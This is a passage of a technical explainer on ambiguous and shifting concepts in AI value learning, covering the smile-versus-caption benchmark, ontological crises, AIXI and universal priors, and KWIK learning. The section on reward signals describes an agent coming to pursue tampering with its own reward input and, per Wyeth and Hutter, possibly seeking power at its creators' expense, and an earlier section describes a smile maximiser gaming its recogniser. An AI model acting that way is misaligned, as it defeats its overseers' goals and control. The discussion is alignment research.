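# Concept change and ambiguity in value learning, and the alternative of approximating an ideal learner

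## What does it mean for a concept to change, or to be ambiguous, while a system learns values?

Value learning is the attempt to have a computer system infer what people want from examples, choices, ratings or instructions. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video stream, but engineers can train a recogniser on labelled pictures. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) proposed the same approach for human goals. Nate Soares wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on making very capable AI systems act as their operators intend. Such a system learns in terms of concepts like "happy", "harmed" or "alive". The examples may fit two concepts equally well, and a concept may split or lose its meaning while the system is still learning.

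The Oxford firm Aligned AI illustrates this difficulty in its *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, released with a collection of face pictures for testing image classifiers. Each picture has a word printed across it. In the labelled part of the collection, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A classifier can therefore get every training picture right by using either the expression or the text. If it is then shown an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" across it, an ordinary neural network might well go by the text, which is more prominent. That is a mistake if the designers wanted it to detect emotion, but correct if they wanted it to read text.

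### The basic terms

A feature is a property that a model uses to describe the world. Two features matter in these pictures. The first, s, is 1 if the face smiles and 0 if it does not. The second, w, is 1 if the word is "HAPPY" and 0 if it is "SAD". A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. For a system that collects pictures of happy people, one candidate is R = s, which gives a point for each smile, and another is R = w, which gives a point each time the word is "HAPPY". On the training pictures s always equals w, so the two candidates give the same rewards.

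The hypothesis class is the set of explanations that a learner can consider. Two yes-or-no features, whether the face smiles and whether the word is "HAPPY", make four kinds of picture, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways of sorting four kinds into "happy" and "not happy". The training pictures show how to sort two of the kinds, which leaves four possible rules for "happy": the face smiles, the word is "HAPPY", both hold, or at least one holds. This is inductive ambiguity, in which two or more concepts fit the training data but disagree about new cases. How far one question to a human reduces it depends on the hypothesis class. If the learner considers only "smile" and "word", one answer about the unsmiling face under "HAPPY" identifies the right rule. If it considers all sixteen rules, the answer "not happy" still leaves two, and the learner has to ask again.

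Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true explanation. Suppose the designers care whether the person is really happy, and polite smiles do not count. No combination of s and w expresses that, so all sixteen rules are wrong, and more pictures of the same sort will not produce a correct one. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues make this point in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) about Bayesian classifiers, which spread probability over many explanations instead of committing to one. Such a classifier becomes uncertain in the right places only if it has "the right variables", which they concede are hard to supply.

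Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later. Aligned AI gives the example of a system that learned from data about adults and then encounters a child. A shift harms a concept when it brings in cases that the four remaining rules classify differently. If the new pictures are darker, or come from another country, but the smiles still match the captions, all four rules classify them the same way and the concept is unharmed.

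A system that acts on what it has learned can do more damage than a classifier, which only produces wrong labels. Soares gives an example similar to the smiling faces. In 2001 the AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training a recogniser of positive human emotion on facial expressions, voices and body language, then building a system to produce as much of that emotion as possible. Soares replies that the system would mostly manufacture animatronic figures that are easy to make. The learned concept leaves out the size and moral worth of whatever is smiling, so the system gets the highest count by making the smallest and easiest things that trigger the recogniser. An optimising system can push a feature to an extreme if that feature never varied in the training data. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

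### Four cases that often go under one name

Writers on the subject tend to conflate several problems. For example, *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses "model splintering" first for a change in the environment that makes an old definition invalid, and soon afterwards for an AI system's move from one imperfect model to another. Either can happen without the other, and the remedies differ.

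The labelled face pictures left it unclear whether the concept was a smiling face or a cheerful caption, because the collection included no unsmiling people under cheerful captions. Such cases already existed when the pictures were collected. Including them would have resolved the ambiguity, and so would asking the designers, who know which of the two they meant.

The usual illustration is a probably untrue story about tanks. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US Army trains an early neural network on photographs of woods with and without half-hidden tanks. The network sorts them well, including pictures held back from training, but fails completely on a new batch. Somebody then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell light from shade. Soares cites this text but says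 the photographs with tanks were the cloudy ones. Taylor and colleagues also cite it, but in their version the network separates Soviet tanks from American ones.

Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that the Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", and that Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word when he reprinted the article in a book the same year. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a long search through the sources, found versions that contradict one another on nearly every detail, and no original report. Its best guess at an origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in Los Angeles, in about the early 1960s, that the network on show had merely learned brightness, though nobody seems to have checked. The most likely candidate for the research behind the talk is a project on aerial photographs by Laveen Kanal and a colleague,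 and an early report from Kanal's team describes a filter that removes absolute brightness from the images.

So the tank story is best treated as a parable. Less dramatic but better-sourced cases make the same point. Franklin and colleagues cite a detector of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that turned out to detect chest drains, which are used to treat the condition, so it was useless for diagnosis. Taylor and colleagues report an account from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had made microscope slides of different kinds of bug on different days, and whose classifier sorted the bugs by the size of the air bubbles in the slides.

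**Features that always occurred together start to occur separately.** Imagine that for years people everywhere caption every photograph of a smile "HAPPY" and never use that caption otherwise. Then a phone app starts stamping "HAPPY" on every picture. Even a perfect sample from the earlier period could not have separated the smile from the caption, because neither had ever appeared without the other.

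Franklin and colleagues give the definition of death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain went with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart in operations from which patients soon recovered. A police system that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Asking people may not be enough to settle such a case, because they never had to choose between the features and may have no answer ready. Franklin and colleagues also claim that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features. They support this with examples more than argument, but the problem arises even if the claim is true of only some of the concepts that people's values depend on.

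**The learner adopts a new model of the world.** This can happen even if nothing outside the learner changes. Suppose the picture system began with a built-in smile detector, but later predicts faces better by modelling the tension in each muscle. The new model has no entry for "smile", so the reward R = s refers to nothing in it. Many patterns of tension are plainly smiles, but grimaces and bared teeth are harder to classify, and the old detector may never have distinguished them from smiles.

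In Soares's version, a system is trained to make diamond, which its programmers define by carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a nuclear model of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and can no longer find any carbon atoms. It becomes indifferent between all outcomes under its best theory, so its behaviour depends on the tiny remaining probability that carbon atoms are fundamental. Researchers call this kind of situation an ontological crisis. *Value Generalisation 2*, a 2026 essay, explains why it is worse for values than for predictions. A system that only predicts may drop the concept "human" once it stops being useful, and experiments will show whether the new model works. A system of values still needs something to play the part of "human", and no experiment shows whether the replacement is the right one.

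**People change what they mean by a word.** The staff who label the pictures used to call anyone who looked cheerful at that moment "happy". Later they keep the word for lasting contentment. The photographs and the learner's model haven't changed, but the same picture now gets a different label. Franklin and colleagues point out that dictionaries regularly revise their definitions and that parliaments spend much of their legal work clarifying concepts when new situations arise. The learner can find out what people mean now by asking again, but their answers won't settle whether the new meaning should govern an instruction given under the old one.

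Real cases can involve more than one of these. Medicine first made it possible for a stopped heart and permanent unresponsiveness to occur separately, and people then redefined "death" in terms of the brain. Statistics has an older and narrower term, concept drift, for a change over time in the relation between inputs and their correct labels, as when spammers reword their messages to get past a filter. The term describes a change in the data, so it does not cover a learner that replaces its own model while the data stay the same.

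### How inductive ambiguity entered the alignment literature

The problem gained its place in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, through a MIRI research programme by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced on 23 December 2014. In their *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, under the heading "Ambiguity Identification", Soares and Fallenstein ask how to find the dimensions that a training set neglects, given that set and a model of the world. They wanted a system that finds such dimensions and queries its operators about them. A few lines earlier, they warn separately that labels stated in terms of the system's own world model are brittle if that model is liable to change. Ambiguous data and a changing model were therefore separate but related problems from the beginning.

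Soares's paper followed on 29 January 2015, the last of the six reports that, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), describe and motivate the agenda. It adds that almost everything is a neglected dimension, so a learner could ask about wind patterns and differences in elevation long before it asks whether the smiling things need brains. The question about brains is obviously more important to a human, but Soares could offer no criterion that a machine could use to identify it as such.

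In 2016, Taylor and colleagues listed the problem first among their eight research topics. They called it "inductive ambiguity identification", a name they credited to Soares and Fallenstein. They stated it somewhat more broadly, as the problem of training systems to detect, and notify people of, cases whose classification is "highly under-determined from the training data". They considered it the same technical challenge as the "robustness to distributional change" that Dario Amodei and others had described that year in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

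In active learning, an existing field of machine learning, a system keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and asks for the labels that will rule some out. Taylor and colleagues thought it promising but not sufficient. The methods of the time mostly assumed either a very simple hypothesis class or test cases drawn from a distribution that the learner could already sample during training. Neither assumption holds if, for example, the Soviets hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks. Finding the edge of a concept is also different from noticing that there are two concepts. A learner that has settled on captions could ask many questions about smudged words without ever asking about an unsmiling face with the caption "HAPPY".

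They set a severe standard, requiring that the system make no significant mistakes after some period. As a precedent, they cited KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a system must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and may give that answer only a limited number of times. A MIRI talk from the same year, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, singled out inductive ambiguity for technical treatment, using both KWIK learning and a Bayesian approach.

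### Two strategies

Both treatments start with a learner that considers the relevant possibilities before it sees any data. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the Franklin primer, objected in 2020 that this habit was widespread: "Most approaches seem to go for approximating an ideal." His examples include AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every program that could be generating its observations, and the universal prior, a starting probability over all computable explanations that favours short programs. He also lists KWIK learning with a full hypothesis class and active inverse reward design, which asks people questions to narrow down a full space of possible "true" reward functions. His last example is Q-learning, a method for learning the long-run value of each action, which allows for any Markov decision process, meaning any world in which the next state depends only on the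 present state and action.

Armstrong proposed studying the step from one imperfect model to the next. Here M∞ is the ideal model, Mᵢ is the learner's current model, and Mᵢ₊₁ is the model it will have after learning something new. Researchers usually ask how well Mᵢ approximates M∞ updated on the evidence so far. Armstrong instead asks how Mᵢ relates to Mᵢ₊₁, and in particular what happens to a concept or reward function that made good sense in Mᵢ but has several natural continuations in Mᵢ₊₁. He called that outcome model splintering, and safely extending the concept to the new model is called concept extrapolation.

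In the face-picture example, as Aligned AI describe it, a Bayesian learner with a full prior would include from the outset both the possibility that the labels track emotion and the possibility that they track text. A standard classifier would hold a single rule and would not revise it on seeing an unlabelled picture of an unsmiling face under "HAPPY". Aligned AI's own method falls between the two, forming both candidate concepts only when such pictures make the difference matter. It does not need every possible meaning of "happy" in advance, but it does need some way to detect when one meaning has become two.

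## How do AIXI and the universal prior deal with change?

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, his ideal agent, in 2000. Nobody can run it, but it shows what learning would look like if a learner always had the right hypothesis among those it considered.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and its environment as two programs that take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. An environment is any rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given all earlier actions and percepts and the action just taken. Hutter assumes only that some computer program could calculate those probabilities.

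### The prior, the mixture and the choice of action

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The universal prior gives each environment the weight 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff arrived at nearly the same prior in 1964 by imagining a universal computer, which can run any program, and choosing the program's bits by coin flips. A particular 10-bit program then comes up with probability 1/1024. Simple environments get most of the weight, but every computable environment gets some.

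AIXI predicts with a weighted average of all these environments, called the mixture and written ξ:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions), summed over all environments ν.

Each new percept changes the weights by Bayes' rule. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues multiply the old weight of an environment ν by the probability ν gave to the percept, then divide by the probability ξ gave to it. An environment therefore gains weight if it predicted the percept better than the average and loses weight if it predicted worse.

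To choose an action, AIXI looks m steps ahead. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, put the whole rule in one line, which in the present notation is:

aₜ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) · ξ(e₁ … eₜ₊ₘ | a₁ … aₜ₊ₘ)

Each "max" ranges over the actions available at a step, and each Σ over the percepts e that might follow. The calculation runs backwards from the end: for each possible history it finds the best last action, then the best action before that, and so on to the present. An action that only yields information is worth taking if the information raises expected later reward by more than the immediate reward lost by taking the action, so AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring.

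According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In any single environment, however, another agent may do better.

### Why the total prediction error is finite

Veness and colleagues prove a limit on how much ξ's predictions can differ from those of the true environment, μ. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible percepts, of the squared difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to that percept. The expected total error over any number of steps is at most K(μ) · ln 2, which is about 83 when K(μ) is 120 bits.

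The proof depends on μ being one of the terms in the mixture. Since ξ is a sum that includes 2^(−K(μ)) · μ, it gives any sequence of percepts at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio μ/ξ for a whole sequence therefore never exceeds K(μ) · ln 2. This logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for the single steps, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. By a standard inequality, the expected logarithm at each step is at least the sum of the squared differences between μ's and ξ's probabilities at that step. The expected total of these squared differences over all steps is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2.

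The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If the true environment behaves in one way for a million steps and then in another, most of the error may come just after the millionth step. The program for that environment includes the time of the change and the new behaviour, so both count towards its K and raise the bound.

The bound also holds for predictions about the results of whatever actions the agent takes, but not for predictions about actions it never tries. Most of AIXI's difficulties come from this limitation.

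### A change of theory in twenty observations

In an invented example, a classical theory of physics needs a program of 100 bits, a quantum theory needs 120, and no other programs are considered. An experiment has four possible readings. The classical theory assigns each a probability of 1/4, while the quantum theory predicts one reading with certainty, and that reading always occurs. Each observation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the quantum theory by 4.

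The odds start at 2^20 to 1 in favor of the classical theory because it is 20 bits shorter. Each observation provides 2 bits of evidence against it, so after n observations the odds are 2^(20 − 2n) to 1.

| Observations so far | Odds, classical to quantum | Weight of the quantum theory | Probability that the mixture gives to the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% | 25% |
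| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| 9 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 11 | 1 to 4 | 80% | 85% |
| 15 | 1 to 1,024 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

The calculation applies the same multiplication by 4 at every observation and never swaps one model for another, though a historian would put the scientific revolution at around the tenth observation. The classical theory stays in the mixture, and a long enough run of contrary readings would make it the favored theory again. With only these two theories, the quantum theory's starting weight is about 2^(−20), so the limit on total squared error is 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9. The actual total is about 7.3, nearly all of it from the first ten predictions.

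AIXI needs no special mechanism for a world that changes its behaviour. The rule "classical for the first 1,000 readings, then quantum" is itself a program, of perhaps 230 bits: 100 for one theory, 120 for the other and about 10 for the date. It makes the same predictions as the classical theory for the first 1,000 readings, so those readings don't lower its weight relative to that theory. Each later reading raises its relative weight by a factor of 4, which makes up its 130-bit handicap in about 65 readings. AIXI would handle the phone app that starts stamping "HAPPY" on every picture in the same way, because its prior already includes programs in which features that usually occur together stop doing so.

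### Why a reward signal leaves nothing to reinterpret

The agent in Soares's diamond example lost its goal because its programmers had defined the goal in terms of carbon atoms, and its new physics had none. AIXI cannot lose its goal in this way, because the reward is part of its percept. Suppose people give it a reward for each diamond. A classical program predicts the reward from the arrangement of atoms, and a quantum program predicts the same reward from something else. Shifting weight between the programs can change AIXI's forecast without changing what it is forecasting, so the programs don't need to share a concept of "diamond".

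Changes in what people mean also reach the agent through its rewards. If the staff who reward the agent start using "happy" only for lasting contentment, the rewards change, and the agent gives more weight to programs that describe such a shift.

The difficulty is that the reward number itself is now the goal. Hutter split the input into observation and reward so that humans could "dictate what is good and what is wrong". But past rewards fit at least two descriptions. The reward may follow diamonds, or it may follow whatever number reaches the agent's input, which has so far depended on diamonds. Both descriptions predict the same rewards until somebody, perhaps the agent, can interfere with the signal. After that, only the second predicts the reward correctly, so an agent that learns more about the world gets further from pursuing diamonds. This is the same ambiguity as the one between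 smiles and captions, except that here better prediction favors the wrong description.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at the expense of its creators, whatever rewards they chose. They credit the argument to a 2022 paper that Hutter wrote with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne. The argument is theoretical and concerns an agent that nobody can build, but it is the main reason people have looked for versions of AIXI with a different kind of goal.

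### Utility functions in place of rewards

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the reward with a utility function, a rule that gives a value to the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Bill Hibbard, whose smile recogniser Soares criticised, made a related proposal in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). Wyeth and Hutter count it among several earlier attempts, and claim that their paper is the first to treat a general class of such functions rigorously. The agent keeps the universal mixture and picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

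Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history must determine the history's utility to within any chosen margin. To show why, they describe an agent that gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. The reward is 0.9 for pressing at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no best policy exists.

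Utility functions with no upper limit also cause problems. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that with such a function, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, given some assumptions, one of which de Blanc calls "not-so-plausible". Roughly, the weights on programs shrink as the programs get longer, but the utilities that short programs can describe grow faster than the weights shrink. A plain count of diamonds has no upper limit, so it would have this problem.

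Wyeth and Hutter focus mostly on hypotheses that stop predicting. The mixture has to include programs that stop producing percepts at some point, because no algorithm can filter them out in advance. The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation and offer another, in which the hypothesis leaves what comes next unspecified. They then value the unspecified future by the worst possible continuation.

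The choice of reading can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the interaction. Rewards count half as much with each step. If silence means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1, so the agent chooses action 1. If silence means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every later step, because the example has no smaller reward. In that worst case, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and say that the ignorance reading does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

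All these functions still assign value to histories, meaning what the agent does and sees, so a good enough forgery of a diamond gets the same value as a real one. To value actual diamonds, designers would need a rule that counts them inside each program in the mixture, but the programs have no common way of representing the world. One may store a list of atoms, another a quantum state, and a third something that nobody would recognise as physics.

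The smooth update then brings back Soares's problem if the designers know how to count diamonds only in the classical theory. After twenty observations, the goal is defined in terms of a theory with about one millionth of the weight, even though the learning has gone perfectly. Translating a goal from one world model to another is a separate problem, and the universal prior doesn't help with it.

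### What depends on the choice of prior

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal computer that runs it. This hardly matters for prediction, because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the computer adds at most a constant number of errors. Hutter hoped for something similar for action, and his main claim was that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". He also noted that no agent that acts can have error bounds as strong as those for prediction.

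Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad a universal prior can be. They take any computable policy π, however foolish, and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, the reward is zero forever. They then form a new prior that gives this environment nearly all the weight and the ordinary mixture the small remainder. The new prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight.

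An agent with this prior follows π. While it does so, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so no observation can shift weight between them. In the two-theories example, the evidence identified the right theory in about twenty steps because the theories predicted different observations, whereas these hypotheses differ only in what would happen if the agent departed from π. If the remainder is about 1%, departing from π has an expected value of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent will stick to π as long as the expected value of following it is higher than that.

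Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. The agent earns an average of 1/3 per bit and never improves, though random guessing would earn 1/2.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but they have no criterion that separates natural universal computers from unnatural ones, and they report that Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one failed. The prior is also not far-fetched by the usual measure, since with a remainder of about 1%, the bad computer needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Imitation in the other direction takes more bits because the translation has to contain π. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still presents the dogmatic prior as the notable example of how a universal prior can keep AIXI from learning to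 act optimally.

The same paper by Leike and Hutter shows that another guarantee, Pareto optimality, is trivial. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy, including one that does nothing. If a second policy is supposed to improve on the first, the two must choose different actions at some point. Some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the first policy's action at that point, and 0 forever to any other agent. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it doesn't meet the definition of an improvement.

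### Hypotheses that the agent never tests

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010, and in more detail in 2013, that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, even in the long run. Leike and Hutter's explanation is that an agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior. It correctly learns the value of the actions it takes, but it may never learn the value of the actions it doesn't take.

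The face pictures show how this applies to ambiguous concepts. Suppose that an agent chooses pictures and gets a reward of 1 for each happy one, and that the programs for "smile" and "caption" have equal weight. Smiling faces with cheerful captions give a reward of 1 under either program. An unsmiling face with a cheerful caption would show which program is right, but its expected reward is only 1/2, and the agent doesn't need the answer while it still has pictures that are safe under both programs. So it doesn't find out what "happy" means while those pictures last, and this does no harm. When they run out, the agent has to guess, and it learns from a single reward whether it guessed right. This is an excellent way to learn if the agent can recover from a mistake, but in the error bound an irreversible mistake counts as one wrong prediction like any other.

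Researchers have tried adding exploration. An agent called BayesExp explores enough to approach optimal behaviour on average over time, whichever universal computer is used. Leike and Hutter point out that this exploration requires taking actions the agent knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They add that an agent can meet the standard by walking into a trap, because the best behaviour available there is easy to find, though nearly worthless. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a similar guarantee for Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were the true one. Catt and colleagues cite a later proof that agents meeting these stronger standards die with certainty.

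The conflict disappears, and Bayesian agents become optimal, if they can always get from any state to any other and care enough about the distant future. But many of the changes that matter for human values, such as a death, cannot be undone.

### How far AIXI is from anything that runs

Calculating the mixture exactly requires knowing which programs will produce another percept and which will run forever without producing one. No algorithm can decide this in general. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) measure how serious this problem is. They call a quantity limit computable if some program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when the guesses are close enough. They argue that an ideal must at least be limit computable to be useful for practical research.

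AIXI is not limit computable. Picking the best action requires knowing whether two actions are exactly tied, and increasingly accurate estimates of their values may never settle this. An agent that accepts an action whose value is within a small margin of the best avoids the problem. That agent is limit computable under a definition of value that does not assume the interaction goes on forever.

Being computable in the limit is still far from being practical. Hutter defined a restricted version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t. It takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, and 2^l is about 10^30 for programs of only 100 bits.

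Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, is a weak assumption for AIXI because the class is so large. The class still excludes some worlds of interest. AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI need not be in the class. Leike's thesis addresses this problem by constructing another large class that contains the agents that learn over it.

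### What approximations have done

A practical agent has to use a smaller class than all programs. Veness and colleagues published the first feasible approximation, usually called Monte Carlo AIXI, in 2011. It averages over models that predict the next bit of input from a limited number of recent bits. Catt and colleagues describe the class as variable-order Markov decision processes, meaning that the number of recent bits a model uses can vary with the situation. The agent samples possible futures at random instead of searching them exhaustively, and it takes more samples for the actions that look promising.

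The tests were small games and puzzles. In Tiger, for example, the agent can open one of two doors, with gold worth 10 behind one and a tiger that costs 100 behind the other, or it can pay 1 to listen for the tiger and hear correctly 85% of the time. With the following experience and search time, the agent came close to the best possible score in eight domains:

| Domain | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle | Search time per cycle |
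|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 0.60 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.1 s |

MC-AIXI matched or beat two competing general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them. They also ran it on a version of Pac-Man with a restricted view, for which nobody knows the best possible score. The games are tiny by present standards, but in 2011 it was notable that one program learned them all without being told the rules.

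While learning, the agent at first chose between 90% and 99.99% of its actions at random, depending on the game, and this share fell over time. It did not rely on AIXI's built-in balance between exploring and earning reward, so the experiments do not show that Bayesian planning explores enough by itself. None of the games changed its rules partway through. In Tiger, each cycle takes up 11 bits and the models use at most the previous 96 bits as context, which is fewer than nine cycles. They estimate probabilities by counting what followed each pattern in the past. If the rules had changed after 25,000 cycles, the new counts would probably have had to outweigh the old ones before the predictions adapted. The full universal mixture, by contrast, contains a short program for "the rules changed at this point".

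Catt and colleagues later replaced most of the planning with Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions and improves on them one step at a time. They prove that its performance approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions, and an approximate version beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. These agents do less planning or modelling, but in practice they too depend on a restricted class.

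With a restricted class, the right theory may again be missing. If the quantum theory in the example had not been in the mixture, its weight would have been zero, and multiplying zero by 4 twenty times still gives zero. The classical theory would have kept all the weight while predicting badly. Veness and colleagues' theorem shows that the total error stays small if the class contains any model close enough to the truth. Errors that keep piling up are therefore a warning that the class has no good model, though they don't show what the missing model is.

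*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) lets an outside source, such as a human expert, provide new knowledge while the agent is running. The system turns that knowledge into new candidate models. The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, is guaranteed to achieve a value approaching that of the best available sequence of models. This standard is weaker than AIXI's because it compares the agent with the models people have given it so far, not with the true environment. In tests that included controlling epidemics on large contact networks, the agent adapted quickly when new knowledge improved its performance.

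A theory added late also needs a starting weight, which the universal prior would have fixed before any data came in. Suppose someone adds the quantum theory after twenty observations. If the agent has kept its records and uses them to update the theory's weight, the odds are immediately 2^20 to 1 in the theory's favour, the same as if it had been included from the start. If the theory starts with its original 20-bit handicap and gets no credit for past observations, it needs ten more observations to reach even odds.

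## How does KWIK learning decide when to ask?

AIXI has nobody to ask, so it has to guess once it runs out of pictures that are safe under every reading of "happy". KWIK learning adds a person who supplies the right answer whenever the learner replies "I don't know". Li, Littman and Walsh developed the idea in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) from existing methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act. Some of those methods explore efficiently because they track which parts of the world they have measured accurately and seek out the rest.

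### The rules of the framework

The learner and its environment both start with the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks one rule from H as the true one. In each round, the environment presents an input, and the learner either predicts the output or replies "I don't know". If any prediction differs from the true output by more than ε, the whole run fails, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.

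The learner observes the correct output, possibly with noise, only after replying "I don't know". The number of these replies must stay below a limit B(ε, δ), which ideally grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. Without this limit, a learner could satisfy the other conditions by always replying "I don't know".

In KWIK learning, an opponent may choose the inputs one at a time. The usual theory of learning from samples instead assumes that the learner first gets labelled examples, and that these and all later inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The difference between the two settings matters for any system whose own actions affect what it sees next. *Ambiguity Detection*, a forum post on cautious classifiers, states that KWIK also assumes independent draws, which contradicts KWIK's definition.

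In ordinary active learning, the learner chooses its own questions, and Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that it may choose "weird" cases from which it learns little. A KWIK learner asks only about inputs it has received. This partly answers Soares's worry that a learner would ask about wind patterns long before it asked about brains, because a KWIK learner would ask about wind only when the label of the current picture might depend on it. But if its hypothesis class contains enough rules about wind, that could be true of nearly every picture.

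### Elimination by disagreement

For a finite class and noise-free answers, Li and colleagues give a simple procedure called the enumeration algorithm:

1. Start with every rule in H as a survivor.
2. When an input arrives, work out the output that each survivor gives for it.
3. If all the outputs are the same, predict that output.
4. If at least two differ, reply "I don't know", observe the correct output, and remove every survivor that gave a different one.

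The algorithm asks only when two surviving rules disagree about the output. At least one of them must be wrong, so each answer removes at least one rule. The true rule never contradicts a correct output, so it always survives. Starting from |H| rules, the algorithm can therefore ask at most |H| − 1 times. When all the surviving rules agree, the algorithm's prediction is correct because the true rule is among them.

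To illustrate how enumeration reduces the number of questions, Li and colleagues describe a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second customer is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. Ten regulars can form 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised the result for each group might have to ask about all of them. Enumeration needs at most 89 questions, because there are only 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker.

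A learner can also use disagreement to find out which kind of rule applies. Suppose one learner assumes that the output is the distance from an unknown point on a line, and another assumes that the output is a straight-line function of the input. Both learn that input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4. The first concludes that the unknown point is 4 and predicts 3 for input 1. The second fits a line with slope 1/3 and predicts 5/3. Because the predictions differ, a learner that combines the two asks for the correct output, which rules out one of the assumptions. Combining k learners in this way takes at most k − 1 more questions than the total they would need separately.

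### How many questions different classes need

Infinite classes can be learnable too. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly crosses a small road network. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three known numbers, with weights the agent does not know. One trip along the middle route shows that a road with numbers (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtraction, a road with (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, whatever the weights are.

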